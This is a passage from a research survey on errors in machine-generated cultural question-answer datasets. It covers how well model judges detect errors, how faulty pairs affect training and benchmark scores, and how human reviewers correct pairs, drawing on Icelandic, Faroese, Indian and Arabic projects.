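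These scores may overstate how well the judges find errors, because earlier versions of the Gemini and GPT models had helped to find the errors. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The precision figures, however, may be too low, because the dataset does not contain every error in the texts, and some of the marks counted as false alarms may point to real errors.

The table shows the range of recall among the six judges with the highest F1 scores.

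| Type of error | Thin or thick | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | Thin | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact about a culture | Thin | 38–69% |
| Claim that is too broad or too narrow | Thick | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation | Thick | 25–55% |
| Missing context | Thick | 19–31% |

Checking facts against outside sources did not reliably identify errors. The researchers had a model extract cultural claims from each sentence and check them against Wikipedia or Google results, treating any unsupported claim as an error. This scored only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. Wikipedia did not support 73% of the claims, often because it had no entry on the subject. Google results supported claims in 2,122 sentences that native speakers had marked as wrong. For example, one response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but presented it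 as mourning for the dead. *Han* is a much broader historical feeling, but no single claim in the sentence was false enough for the search to catch.

Models built for a particular region did no better. On Korean responses in Korean, the Korean models EXAONE 4.5 and A.X 4.0 Light scored 0.24 and 0.18, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.48. The Korean models were smaller, so the comparison shows only that local training did not make up for the difference in general ability.

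Giving Gemma 4 31B a taxonomy of error types with definitions and examples raised its recall from 34% to 39%. The gain was larger for thick errors (6.8 points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). But precision fell from 60% to 52%, so F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, guidance raised recall of thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 points, but F1 fell slightly.

Showing Gemma only examples of thin errors reduced its recall in four of the five thick categories. A prompt whose examples are all wrong dates and misspelled names may therefore make a judge less likely to detect other kinds of error.

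Judges should do better on short question-answer pairs, and newer models may have improved. But an explanatory answer about a festival is much like the responses in JuICE.

### Why filters are still worth using

Model judges are cheap. At DeepSeek's rate of $0.325 per 1,000 pairs, judging all 131,494 temple pairs would cost about $43. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need roughly 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

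Model judges also apply the same instructions to every pair without getting tired, while people are less uniform. In JuICE, native speakers confirmed 64% to 87% of the errors that another native speaker had marked, depending on the country and language, and 84% to 93% of the errors that models had marked. This is partly because models tend to mark thin errors, which are easier to confirm, but a judge's objections are still usually worth checking. However, a consistent judge will also repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset, while the mistakes of several tired reviewers might be more scattered.

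Strict filters can produce very clean data if a project has material to spare. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) used a model to write paraphrases and opposites of stereotypes in several languages, then filtered them automatically. People accepted more than 90% of the surviving items in every language, and more than 95% in English and Chinese. They also accepted many items that the filters had rejected, but the project could tolerate this loss because it still had about nine paraphrases for each stereotype.

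A dataset about a small town has no such surplus, so a strict filter can change what it covers. In the temple dataset, filtering reduced the share of explanatory questions from about 17% to 12%. The human raters had given explanations the top mark about as often as they gave it to short facts, so the judge may have removed good explanations along with bad ones.

Filters can also help reviewers find the pairs that most need attention. In the Indian project, native speakers had to change 54.8% of the items that the judge still rejected after correction, about twice the rate of invalid items among those it accepted. Reviewers can therefore use their time efficiently by reading the rejected items first, and they can keep the 45.2% that were acceptable.

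But the judge rejected only about 5% of all items, by the project's percentages. If the native speakers' sample is representative of the items the judge accepted, roughly nine out of ten faulty items passed. Reviewers who read only the rejected items would never see them, so a project also needs people to check a random sample of the accepted items.

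## What uncorrected pairs do to trained models and test scores

When faulty pairs get past the filters, their effect on test scores is much easier to work out than their effect on trained models. If a test's answer key has the wrong date for Kelvara's flood, every model that gives the right date loses a point. In training, the same error is one example among many thousands and may have no noticeable effect on the model.

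### Training on a known share of generated answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed training experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They set the bias ratio, the share of generated, possibly biased examples in the training set, to 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The cultural training set always had 2,833 examples, so at 10% about 283 generated examples replaced real ones.

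The real examples were questions from two international opinion surveys, with people's average answers as the reference. One question asks how strongly respondents agree that making their parents proud has been a main goal in life. To produce the biased examples, the team had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answer in an assigned role, such as a person influenced by Spanish culture or someone named María. Other prompts described two people from different cultures and asked which would agree more. The team then trained the same model on the mixture of real and biased examples for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture.

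Li and colleagues tested the resulting models on 16 existing test sets with 16,980 items. Seven sets dealt directly with bias, for example by asking the model to recognize homophobic posts or insults. On these, performance fell even at small ratios of generated data and kept falling as the ratio rose. On the other nine, which covered less related tasks such as detecting spam or vulgar language, ratios of 10% and 20% generally improved performance, and for Spanish even 50% did. Li and colleagues suggest that a little generated data helps the model generalize. The changes were no more than a few points on a 100-point scale. The grouping is also debatable, since a Portuguese set on misogyny counts as directly related to bias but a Spanish set built to identify misogyny does not.

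The team also had the trained models write stories about characters with typical names from each culture. The share of negative adjectives rose for Arabic characters at ratios of 20% and 50%, and fell for Spanish characters at every ratio.

The prompts deliberately induced the bias, so these figures do not measure the effect of an ordinary dataset. A generator that writes about Lamp Night from an encyclopedia passage is not instructed to play a Spaniard or to guess which of two cultures cares more about parents. The bias ratio also counts every generated example, including those that matched the survey answers. In their assigned roles, the models agreed with the survey answers roughly 35% to 60% of the time, so at a ratio of 20%, about 8% to 13% of the training answers would differ from people's.

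In a parallel experiment on gender, one prompt was neutral and closer to normal practice than the others. It asked for a 100-word biography of, for example, a dentist. Training on these biographies produced the largest disparities of any prompt type when the model chose job candidates by name. Across the prompt types, the trained models also chose candidates with Arabic names less often and those with Spanish names more often, although the experiment was about gender.

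### Repeated rounds and attempted remedies

Developers often use one model's output to train the next, so Li and colleagues repeated this process for five rounds, using data in which neutral biographies made up half. The models became worse at recognizing both men's and women's professions from their biographies. The salaries they recommended rose for men and fell for women, by a few thousand dollars at most. The repeated rounds covered only this gender data, so it is unknown whether errors about culture would build up in the same way.

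The direction of the effect was hard to predict, and counting the men and women in the training data would have given the wrong answer in several cases. Llama's neutral biographies were mostly of women in five of the six professions, yet the salary gap widened in favor of men. In a larger experiment on GPT-4o-mini, with half of 89,600 examples replaced, the shift favored women. Four Qwen models shifted toward men and a DeepSeek model toward women.

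Li and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which leave the generated answers as they are.

| Remedy | How it works | Where it helped | Where it did little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A sentence before each generated text states that it may contain bias | Recognizing professions, recommending salaries | Choosing candidates, most cultural tasks |
| Masking | A placeholder replaces words such as "Arabic" | Some cultural tasks at low bias ratios | Higher ratios, and bias that no single word carries |
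| Alignment penalty | Training penalizes differences between the model's average internal representations of real and generated text | Choosing candidates and recommending salaries, especially at low ratios | Cultural examples that differ from real ones only in their answers |

None of the three did particularly well in the simplest cultural case, where the prompt named one culture and the question was the same as in the survey. Only the answer differed from the real data, as when a dataset pairs a sound question with a wrong reference answer. Li and colleagues conclude that remedies during training are not enough for subtle biases and that the data needs to be generated more carefully.

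### What models learn from pairs in pretraining

Developers now also add synthetic pairs to pretraining, where there are far more of them, too many for anyone to read. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian search company Yandex, describes the effects of adding pairs that a search system had generated from retrieved documents.

Some of the questions were ambiguous. One Russian question about crows and their eggs could be about how many eggs they lay, how long they sit on them or when they breed. The stored answer gave 4 to 6 eggs, between late March and May. After training the model, the developers asked it a similarly worded question that was meant to be about incubation time, and it replied with the number of eggs. When they put one unrelated question and answer before this question, the model gave the breeding season. With two, it gave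 the correct incubation time, 18 to 19 days.

Other pairs had a fixed format. Answers about a person's age always added the date of birth and, for the dead, the date of death. The model then started to confuse ages with dates. If the prompt contained an example giving Pushkin's year of birth, and the question was how old the poet Lermontov was, the model answered "1814", the year Lermontov was born. The training answers were correct, and a reviewer who saw one of them would probably have kept the extra dates, but repeating the pattern caused the confusion.

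After Yandex reworded the pairs in various styles and placed them in different contexts, the developers no longer saw either effect in the examples they tested. They describe only a handful of examples and give no failure rates, so the fix looks promising, but it is unclear how widely it works.

A related problem arose with pairs written from long documents. Because the documents always contained the answer, the model learned to rely on whatever text it received. Adding irrelevant documents to factual questions cut its scores by 30% to 40%. After the developers included training pairs with irrelevant documents, the drop was only 10%. Generating pairs from source passages guards against invented facts, but a dataset made up entirely of such pairs can teach a model to rely on irrelevant text.

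Synthetic pairs can also be useful in pretraining. In small experiments, the developers took encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to an internal test and compared ways of training on them. Repeating the original pages gave a score of 59.5%. Compared with that score, using only question-answer pairs added 0.1 points, using both pages and pairs added 3.2, and using pages, pairs and rewritten versions of the pages added 6.9. The internal test was an early version of a test whose questions a language model had also written from encyclopedia articles, so part of the gain may come from a familiar format.

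Generated text can also bring more factual errors into pretraining. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes new documents based on real ones. A model judge checked 10,000 documents from each source and found factual errors in 1.81% of the real ones and a larger share of the synthetic ones. The gap narrowed considerably when the generator had more real documents to learn from. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis that includes this work, reports the same pattern. The documents were general web text, and a model judge will miss many errors about obscure local facts, so the true error rates are probably higher for both.

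### Whether corrected pairs train better models

None of this shows how much a trained model would gain if people corrected its training pairs. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on raw cultural pairs and another on the same pairs after correction, keeping the number of pairs and their subjects the same. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Pragyaan* (2025) describes the sort of training data this test would need, in which people edited translated and generated text in Indian languages for grammar and cultural fit.

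The nearest evidence comes from other subjects. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) trained GPT-4o on answers in specialist domains and varied the share that was wrong. The original model answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly and beat nearly every version trained on a significant amount of wrong material. Even 10% wrong answers made the trained model give significantly more harmful replies. When most of the data was wrong, subtle errors did more damage to the model's behavior than obvious ones, though the effect of subtle errors faded faster as the share of correct data grew. These results are a good reason to correct training data in general, but the experiment used wrong answers deliberately, and a stray wrong date for a festival may do much less harm.

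Other evidence suggests that correction may help less. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) further trained an existing assistant model on data rich in cultural content, and results on several multilingual tests ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.0. Good cultural material can evidently fail to help if developers add only a small amount at the end of training, which may cause the model to lose other abilities.

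Even training on correct facts can cause errors. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on facts it did not know, such as the language of an obscure book, can start giving wrong answers about facts it did know. The paper interprets this as forgetting. Corrected pairs about a small town contain mostly facts that are new to the model. They should teach it fewer falsehoods than uncorrected pairs would, but they carry the same risk of forgetting.

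### How wrong reference answers change a score

The effect on a test score follows from simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of reference answers that are wrong and *a* the model's accuracy on the remaining questions. Let *g* be how often the model repeats the wrong reference answer when there is one. If the marker accepts only what matches the reference, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + eg

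Suppose *a* is 80% and *e* is 15%. The first term is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. A model that never repeats the wrong answers scores 68%. One that repeats half of them gains 0.15 × 0.50, or 7.5 points, and scores 75.5%. The table shows other cases. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Model | Accuracy on sound questions | Wrong answers repeated | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the generator | 80% | 0% | 68.0% |
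| Shares half of the generator's errors | 80% | 50% | 75.5% |
| Weaker, but shares half of the errors | 75% | 50% | 71.3% |
| Repeats every error | 80% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 85.0% |

The third model scores higher than the first despite being less accurate. Under these assumptions, a model that shares half of the errors could be almost 9 points less accurate than an unrelated one and still get the same score. A model's score exceeds its true accuracy on the sound questions whenever *g* is greater than *a*, as in the fourth row.

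The wrong answers in a synthetic test are the generator's own mistakes. The generator will tend to repeat them when it takes the test, and so will models that learned from similar data. The problem is worse when one generator writes a whole dataset and developers split it into training and test parts, as with the pairs about Indian temples. A model can then learn the generator's errors from the training part and earn points for repeating them on the test part.

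Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on wrong multiple-choice options, which gives a rough idea of how large *g* might be. If a model misses half of the questions that the generator got wrong, *g* would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, and the score in the example would be 72.5%. Open questions have more possible wrong answers, so models may agree less often.

The figure also varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models' repeated answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Of the cases in which at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs. Since these cases include those in which only the second model erred, *g* would be at least as high.

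A test's makers cannot always tell which models are related. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. After accounting for accuracy and other factors, they found that coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points in the two multiple-choice collections. Leaving models from the generator's company out of a ranking would therefore remove only part of the problem.

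### Tests that favor the model that wrote them

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this advantage directly. Seven models each wrote a test of mathematical reasoning and one of language understanding, and all seven took every test. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score on the same test, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-made test. Models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. At that rate, a model with an average score on the human-made mathematics test would score about 10% above average on its own.

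The researchers then separated three causes of a generator's advantage. To measure the effect of wrong reference answers, they kept the human-written questions and had a model write the answers. Wrong answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the choice of questions and familiar wording. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators for some measurements, and because the three effects add up to more than the total advantage. They still suggest that correcting the reference answers would remove most of the advantage, though neither test was about culture.

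In languages with little text, the questions themselves may matter more. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, translate one another's texts into English and judge the translations. On average over the four languages, each model ranked itself first. The scoring used no reference answers, so errors in them cannot explain the result. When an independent scoring program replaced the model judges, the models' advantage on their own texts shrank but did not disappear.

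The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model reused a narrow set of phrases, which it could translate better than the other models could. In 22% of Gemini's texts, the repetition was severe enough to count as a breakdown. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias, though not equally for all three models. The study concerns translation, but a model that generates Faroese or Hausa questions may well be repetitive too, and correcting its answers would not make the questions more varied.

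### Models that mark the answers

In the tests so far, a program marked replies by comparing two strings of text. For open questions, testers usually have a language model judge whether a reply agrees with the reference answer. Arnardóttir and colleagues checked how well this works for questions about Icelandic culture and history. GPT-4o rated replies as poor, fair or excellent, and people used the same instructions to rate 100 replies from GPT-4o and 100 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

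The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 for GPT-4o's replies and from 0.75 to 0.82 for Claude's. The judge gave the same rating as a person in 91% of comparisons for GPT-4o's replies and 87% for Claude's. Most disagreements were between neighboring ratings, and the judge was usually stricter because it penalized extra information. With the three ratings scored as 0, 0.5 and 1, people gave GPT-4o's replies an average of 53.0% and the judge gave them 49.5%. For Claude's replies, the averages were 51.3% and 49.5%. So GPT-4o did not favor its own replies in this small sample.

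In some of the disagreements, the judge appears to have used its own knowledge. In half of the cases that the judge rated fair and a person rated poor, the reply was factually correct, but the reference answer did not show this. Arnardóttir and colleagues consider the effect limited, because the judge never rated a reply excellent unless it matched the reference in meaning.

The effect is much larger when the reference contradicts the judge's own answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark replies against them. A good judge should then accept a reply that matches the new reference, however odd it is. The table shows how often four of the judges marked correctly on a set of science questions. With the original references, each of the four was right at least 91% of the time.

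| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting replies that matched the reference. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. Changing the reference to match the judge's own knowledge almost eliminated the difference, which is good evidence that this knowledge was the cause.

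Lee and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation, but in their tests GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on each of the four datasets, which suggests that newer models have largely overcome it. *Task Matters* (2025) warns instead that stronger models may make the problem worse. Its evidence is indirect, since it concerns how badly GPT-5.2 answered from memory when the prompt contained conflicting text.

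A judge model that relies partly on its training data, not just the reference answers, can hide some errors in a test. If the stored date for Kelvara's flood is wrong and the judge learned the right one in training, it may accept a correct reply that strict marking would reject. But it can also undo a reviewer's work. If most websites give 1738 and a local historian has corrected the reference answer to 1783, a judge that learned the date from those websites may mark 1783 wrong. Projects that correct widely repeated mistakes can test for this as Lee and colleagues did, by giving the judge a few dozen deliberately altered reference answers and checking whether it follows them.

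## How reviewers correct pairs and remove unsupported claims

The simplest correction is to replace one wrong detail in a reference answer, as when a historian changes 1738 to 1783. Many faulty pairs require more decisions, because one sentence can combine a true statement, a wrong date and an invented detail, and the question can also contain a mistake.

### Checking a pair claim by claim

Projects differ in their rules, but a reviewer who has the source passage can work in this order:

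1. Read the passage before the pair. A fluent question makes whatever it assumes seem established, so it is safer to know the facts first.
2. Check the question's premise. The names, dates and relationships that a question takes for granted need support as much as the answer does.
3. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
4. Look for support for each claim in the passage, or elsewhere if the project allows it, and note where the support is.
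5. Keep the supported claims, correct those that the source contradicts, and delete those that have no support. If the question no longer has a supported answer, discard the pair.
6. Read the repaired pair as a whole, since a deletion can change the meaning of the words around it.

Suppose a language model generates the question "Which flood does Lamp Night, Kelvara's oldest festival, commemorate?" and the answer "The flood of 1738, which swept away the town mill. Ferrymen carried the townspeople to safety."

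| Claim | What the passage has on it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp Night is Kelvara's oldest festival | Nothing | Delete from the question |
| It commemorates a flood | The same | Keep |
| The flood happened in 1738 | 1783 | Correct |
| The flood swept away the town mill | Nothing | Delete |
| Ferrymen carried the townspeople to safety | The same | Keep |

A reviewer who checked only the date would have fixed one fault out of three.

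In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labelled 1,913 claims from language models' answers. They read the question and the full answer and inspected the evidence before labelling each claim. If the evidence refuted a claim, they marked the words that were wrong. They also recorded the web address and passage behind each judgment.

Those records make the work easier to check. Two other people relabelled 50 claims using the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. This shows that different people read the same passage in the same way. Because these two people did not search for evidence themselves, their labels can't confirm that the first annotators had found the right passage.

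The work cost about $7.50 per claim. At that rate, checking the five claims about Lamp Night would cost $37.50, while a model can write a pair for less than a tenth of a cent. Checking claims against a supplied passage should be much cheaper, because the annotators in this study had no existing verdicts to start from.

### When deletion is safer than correction

A reviewer only has to establish that a claim lacks support to delete it, but has to know what should replace it to correct it. The reviewer in Kelvara may not know whether the flood destroyed the mill, but the answer is sound without that claim. A guessed correction could be worse than the original error, since users will trust it more if they know a person has approved the pair.

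*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic dataset of 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Experts wrote the questions and reference answers, and Fanar-1-9B, a small Arabic-focused model, answered the questions. The experts labelled a response as hallucinated if it contained any false or unsupported claim, even if its main point was correct.

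In one example, the model had to name the chapter of the Qur'an that has two places for prostration. It answered "Surah al-Hajj, verses 18 and 29". The chapter is right, but the second verse should be 77. The expert marked only the number 29 as the error and wrote a short explanation, but the whole response counts as hallucinated under the labelling rule.

A reviewer who can consult the Qur'an should change 29 to 77, which gives the fullest answer. One who can't should delete both verse numbers, because the question asks only for the chapter. Deleting just the wrong number would leave "Surah al-Hajj, verse 18", which contradicts the question by suggesting that the chapter has only one such place.

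The strict rule has an advantage for training data, because a model can learn a false detail as easily as a false main point. But it makes error rates look high. The experts labelled 44.7% of the responses as hallucinated, and a rule that considered only the main answer would have given a lower figure. The rate also varied with length:

| Length of response | Labelled as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 20.2% |
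| 6–15 words | 34.0% |
| 16–30 words | 59.3% |
| 31–60 words | 51.3% |
| Over 60 words | 56.1% |

Harder questions may explain part of this pattern, but longer answers also contain more claims that can be wrong, so cutting an answer down to what the question asks is a reasonable precaution. Reviewers should also keep reading after they find an error, since 22% of the hallucinated responses contained more than one.

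The guidelines also allowed different spellings of a name, and dates in either the Islamic or the Gregorian calendar if they referred to the same event, so that annotators would not correct sound answers. Two research assistants then checked the experts' work and agreed closely with their labels (a kappa of 0.92). However, they were reviewing finished annotations, which probably made agreement more likely than if they had labelled from scratch.

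Deleting unsupported details may leave an answer true but less informative, and it can make an answer about history misleading. If the death toll in an answer about a massacre has no support, deleting the whole clause could remove the fact that anyone died. The reviewer can often make the claim less specific instead, for example by replacing "412 people died" with "many people died", if the source supports that.

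Deletion is riskier when a program makes the decision. In an audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked 300 claims that an automatic checker had labelled as supported or unsupported. They agreed on only about 78% of the claims, which suggests that some were hard to judge. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. At that rate, a program that deleted every claim labelled "unsupported" would remove about 35 supported claims in every 100 deletions. The sample was balanced across types of claim, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. It seems better to have a reviewer look at the flagged claims than to delete them automatically.

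Discarding whole pairs loses even more. The team behind *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test for hallucination detectors, removed every answer that contained an ambiguous claim. This kept 75.6% of the answers but only 60.8% of the claims, because long answers were more likely to contain a doubtful one. The removed answers averaged 8.5 claims and the remaining ones 4.3. (The paper gives 5.3 for the removed answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering.)

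Models made these decisions in *MUCH*, but human reviewers who discard every pair with a doubtful claim would also lose more of the answers that make many claims. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being doubtful, reviewers would keep 95% of answers with one claim but only 66% (0.95⁸) of answers with eight. Deleting only the doubtful claims keeps more of the explanatory answers.

### Repairing a question about a missing son

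Sometimes only the question needs correcting. One question in *MultiWikiQA* asks for the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, whom the article never mentions, while the stored answer names Salvör Nordal's parents. Ingimundarson and colleagues add that only one Icelander has ever been called Sigurjón Nordal, and that he has nothing to do with the subject.

The dataset's automatic checks could not catch this, because Smart's program only confirmed that each pair was in the right format and that the answer appeared word for word in the article. The names of Salvör's parents appear there, so they pass whatever the question is. The volunteers' ratings for naturalness, which averaged about 2.7 out of 3 in Icelandic, would not have revealed it either, since the question is fluent.

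Nobody has established whether the generator made up the wrong name when it had the article as input or at the next step, when the same model reworded the question "as much as possible" without access to the article.

A reviewer who follows the steps above will stop at the premise, but the answer's claim that these two people are Salvör's parents is still supported. The table shows the possible repairs.

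| Repair | Result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the question | "Who are Salvör Nordal's parents?", with the stored answer | The best repair, since the article supports it |
| Correct the answer | The original question, with the real Sigurjón's parents | Needs another source, and the answer would not be in the article |
| Substitute a similar name | "Which married couple had the son Sigurður Nordal?" | Looks plausible but has no support |
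| Delete the name | "Which married couple had a son?" | Has countless answers |
| Write a new pair | "Where did Salvör Nordal take her doctorate?" "The University of Calgary." | Usable in this dataset only if the article contains the fact |
| Discard the pair | Nothing | Safe, but loses a usable fact |

The most tempting mistake is to substitute a similar name. A reviewer might assume that the generator meant Sigurður Nordal, a famous scholar of the Icelandic sagas, and got his first name wrong. But he was born in 1886, and Salvör Nordal became Iceland's Ombudsman for Children in 2017, according to the office's official profile, *Salvör Nordal (hún/she)*, so they cannot have the same parents. A younger relative may share his name, but the reviewer would need a source for that too.

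This example also shows why the reviewer needs the article. Someone who checked the question with a search engine might find the real Sigurjón Nordal and conclude that the premise was sound.

### From 41,569 articles to 1,900 pairs

The review of *WikiQA-IS*, the dataset on Icelandic culture and history, is well documented. Arnardóttir and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo every Icelandic Wikipedia article of at least 250 characters, along with some longer news stories from RÚV, Iceland's national broadcaster. The table shows what happened to both sets during the process.

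| Stage | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| Articles used | 41,569 | 6,672 |
| Pairs left after the score filter | 12,119 | 1,322 |
| Pairs reviewed | 2,116 | 274 |
| Pairs kept | 1,900 | 100 |
| Retention rate | 89.8% | 36.5% |

The prompt required one general question per article, with the shortest possible answer and no reference to the article in the question. If either the question or the answer depended on a time, both had to give the date. Neither could describe anything as current, because the pair would soon be outdated. For articles unrelated to Icelandic culture or history, the model was supposed to return an empty result.

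In the same reply, GPT-4-turbo scored the article and its own question from 0 to 1. The team kept a pair only if both scores were at least 0.7, a threshold it chose by intuition after looking at examples. The scores covered relevance to Iceland and general quality. The prompt did not ask the model to assess whether the answer was true, so although the filter removed 71% of the Wikipedia material, there is little reason to expect the rest to be accurate.

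Next, a separate program corrected spelling and grammar. It changed 26.5% of the questions and 42.0% of the answers, partly because GPT-4-turbo made mistakes in Icelandic noun endings.

One native speaker with a degree in linguistics then reviewed part of the material, with the source text available. The written guidelines had four requirements:

- The question and answer are in Icelandic.
- They relate to Icelandic culture or history.
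- The pair contains a single question, and the answer is unambiguous and adds nothing further.
- The text is natural and has no spelling or grammar errors.

The third requirement leads the reviewer to delete extra details, whether or not they are true. But the list of requirements does not include that the source must support the answer. The reviewer evidently checked this at least some of the time, because Arnardóttir and colleagues report substantial revisions based on the source documents. Still, another person could follow the same list and approve a fluent, relevant and unambiguous answer with the wrong date.

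Most of the pairs that the reviewer kept needed some correction, although Arnardóttir and colleagues present the 89.8% retention rate as evidence that their generation process works well. The reviewer kept 2,000 of 2,390 pairs in total, so fewer than 1,000, or less than 42% of those reviewed, can have passed unchanged. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because the corrections ranged from small spelling changes to rewritten answers, and the paper does not report how many were factual. Ingimundarson and colleagues later found errors among the reviewed pairs, so approval does not guarantee that a pair is sound.

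Arnardóttir and colleagues attribute the low acceptance rate for news to its subject matter, since most news has little to do with culture or history, so the rejected answers weren't necessarily false. But the generator had scored all 274 news pairs at 0.7 or higher, partly for relevance, and the reviewer rejected 174 of them, so the score was a poor guide, at least for news, to what a person would accept.

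Arnardóttir and Einarsson (2024) released the 2,000 approved pairs as a "gold" set and 10,644 unreviewed pairs as a "silver" set. The silver set contains 9,610 pairs from Wikipedia and 1,034 from news. If the reviewed pairs were typical, a reviewer would reject about 980 of the Wikipedia pairs and 660 of the news pairs, together 15% of the silver set, and would correct most of the rest.

Labelling the two sets separately lets users decide how much risk to accept. Only the gold set is formatted for two common testing systems, so a tester is less likely to use unreviewed pairs by accident. A developer looking for training data may still prefer the silver set because it is five times larger.

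The test results could also have guided a second review. For 488 of the questions, none of the 30 models gave even a partly correct answer. Many of these questions are probably obscure, but a wrong reference answer would produce the same result, so they would be worth checking for remaining errors.

### Why retention rates are hard to compare

Simonsen and colleagues also used GPT-4-turbo to write questions from Wikipedia, in their case for Faroese, a language closely related to Icelandic. But they kept only 48.4% of the 4,130 question-answer pairs they reviewed.

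| Decision | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as generated | 1,759 | 42.6% |
| Kept after correcting the question | 241 | 5.8% |
| Rejected because of the question | 1,908 | 46.2% |
| Rejected because of the answer | 222 | 5.4% |

Much of the gap in retention rates comes from the review rules. The Faroese reviewer could correct a question but not an answer, because every answer in *FoQA* has to appear word for word in the article. The reviewer also corrected only a selection of the faulty questions. If the reviewer had successfully corrected them all, the retention rate would have been 94.6%, higher than for the Icelandic Wikipedia pairs. The share of pairs that passed unchanged was 42.6% in Faroese and below 42% in Icelandic, so the drafts may have been closer in quality than the retention rates suggest.

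The 5.4% of pairs rejected because of their answers probably underestimates the share of wrong answers. The reviewer checked grammar first and rejected the whole pair if the question was ungrammatical, so the 5.4% leaves out wrong answers to ungrammatical questions. Most of the faults were grammatical, so repairing the questions would save many sound answers if a team has enough time from native speakers.

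Simonsen and colleagues also had the approved pairs checked again, half by the original reviewer and half by a second native speaker. The reviewers found 41 mistakes, about 2% of the pairs first marked as correct. The true figure may be higher, since people tend to miss their own errors a second time.

The Faroese release also includes all the drafts and a file of rejected pairs, so others can study what the reviewer removed. That file has 2,395 pairs, but the counts above add up to only 2,130 rejections, and the paper does not explain the difference. The Icelandic release lists no file of rejected pairs.

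The corrected questions also allowed a small test of whether GPT-4-turbo, which wrote the original questions, does better on its own wording. It did significantly better on the corrected versions, so correcting the language did not remove an advantage for the generator here.

### Checking facts before writing questions

A project can also do part of the review earlier. For *VIRAASAT* (Surana, Maji and colleagues, 2026), thirteen university students from different Indian states collected information on more than 700 festivals, dishes, crafts and other cultural items. They recorded each item's source, state and description, and were told to discard anything factually doubtful.

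A program, not a language model, then combined the items into questions by picking two from the same state and inserting clues about them into a template. One question asks which savory fried bread made from powdered rice comes from the state where people celebrate Baha Parab, a spring festival of the Santhal people. The answer is *dhooska*, and the state linking the two is Jharkhand. Each fact can appear in several questions, so checking it once at the start saves work, but an error missed in that check can also appear in several questions.

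The students also reviewed the finished questions. They corrected the language and removed clues that gave away the answer, a task that language models had performed inconsistently. They then judged whether each question was correct and represented the culture authentically. The authenticity criterion gives reviewers a reason to report a thick error, such as a misleading description. The Icelandic and Faroese guidelines did not explicitly mention such errors. Several people checked each question and voted anonymously on whether to include it. The final dataset has 3,218 questions.

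Surana and colleagues describe the reviewers as experts and report a kappa of 0.92, which measures how much the reviewers agreed rather than how well they knew each region. The 13 reviewers were students and could have come from at most 13 of India's 36 states and territories, so most regions had no reviewer of their own. The Baha Parab question is written as if the festival pointed only to Jharkhand, although Santhals also live in neighboring states such as West Bengal. A reviewer who knew this could object to the premise and still be outvoted by several who didn't.

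For cultural questions, it may be better to reopen a case after one informed objection. Bekhouche and colleagues did something similar with their Arabic dataset, where assistants returned disputed or uncertain cases to the expert on that subject for a final decision.

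## How much review improves the data

A retention rate shows how much a reviewer changed or threw out, but not how many faults remain. Other people have to check the finished pairs to find the remaining faults, and check similar unreviewed pairs to tell whether the review made the difference. The Icelandic audit, which supplied several of the examples above, is the broadest attempt to do both.

### An audit of twelve Icelandic tests

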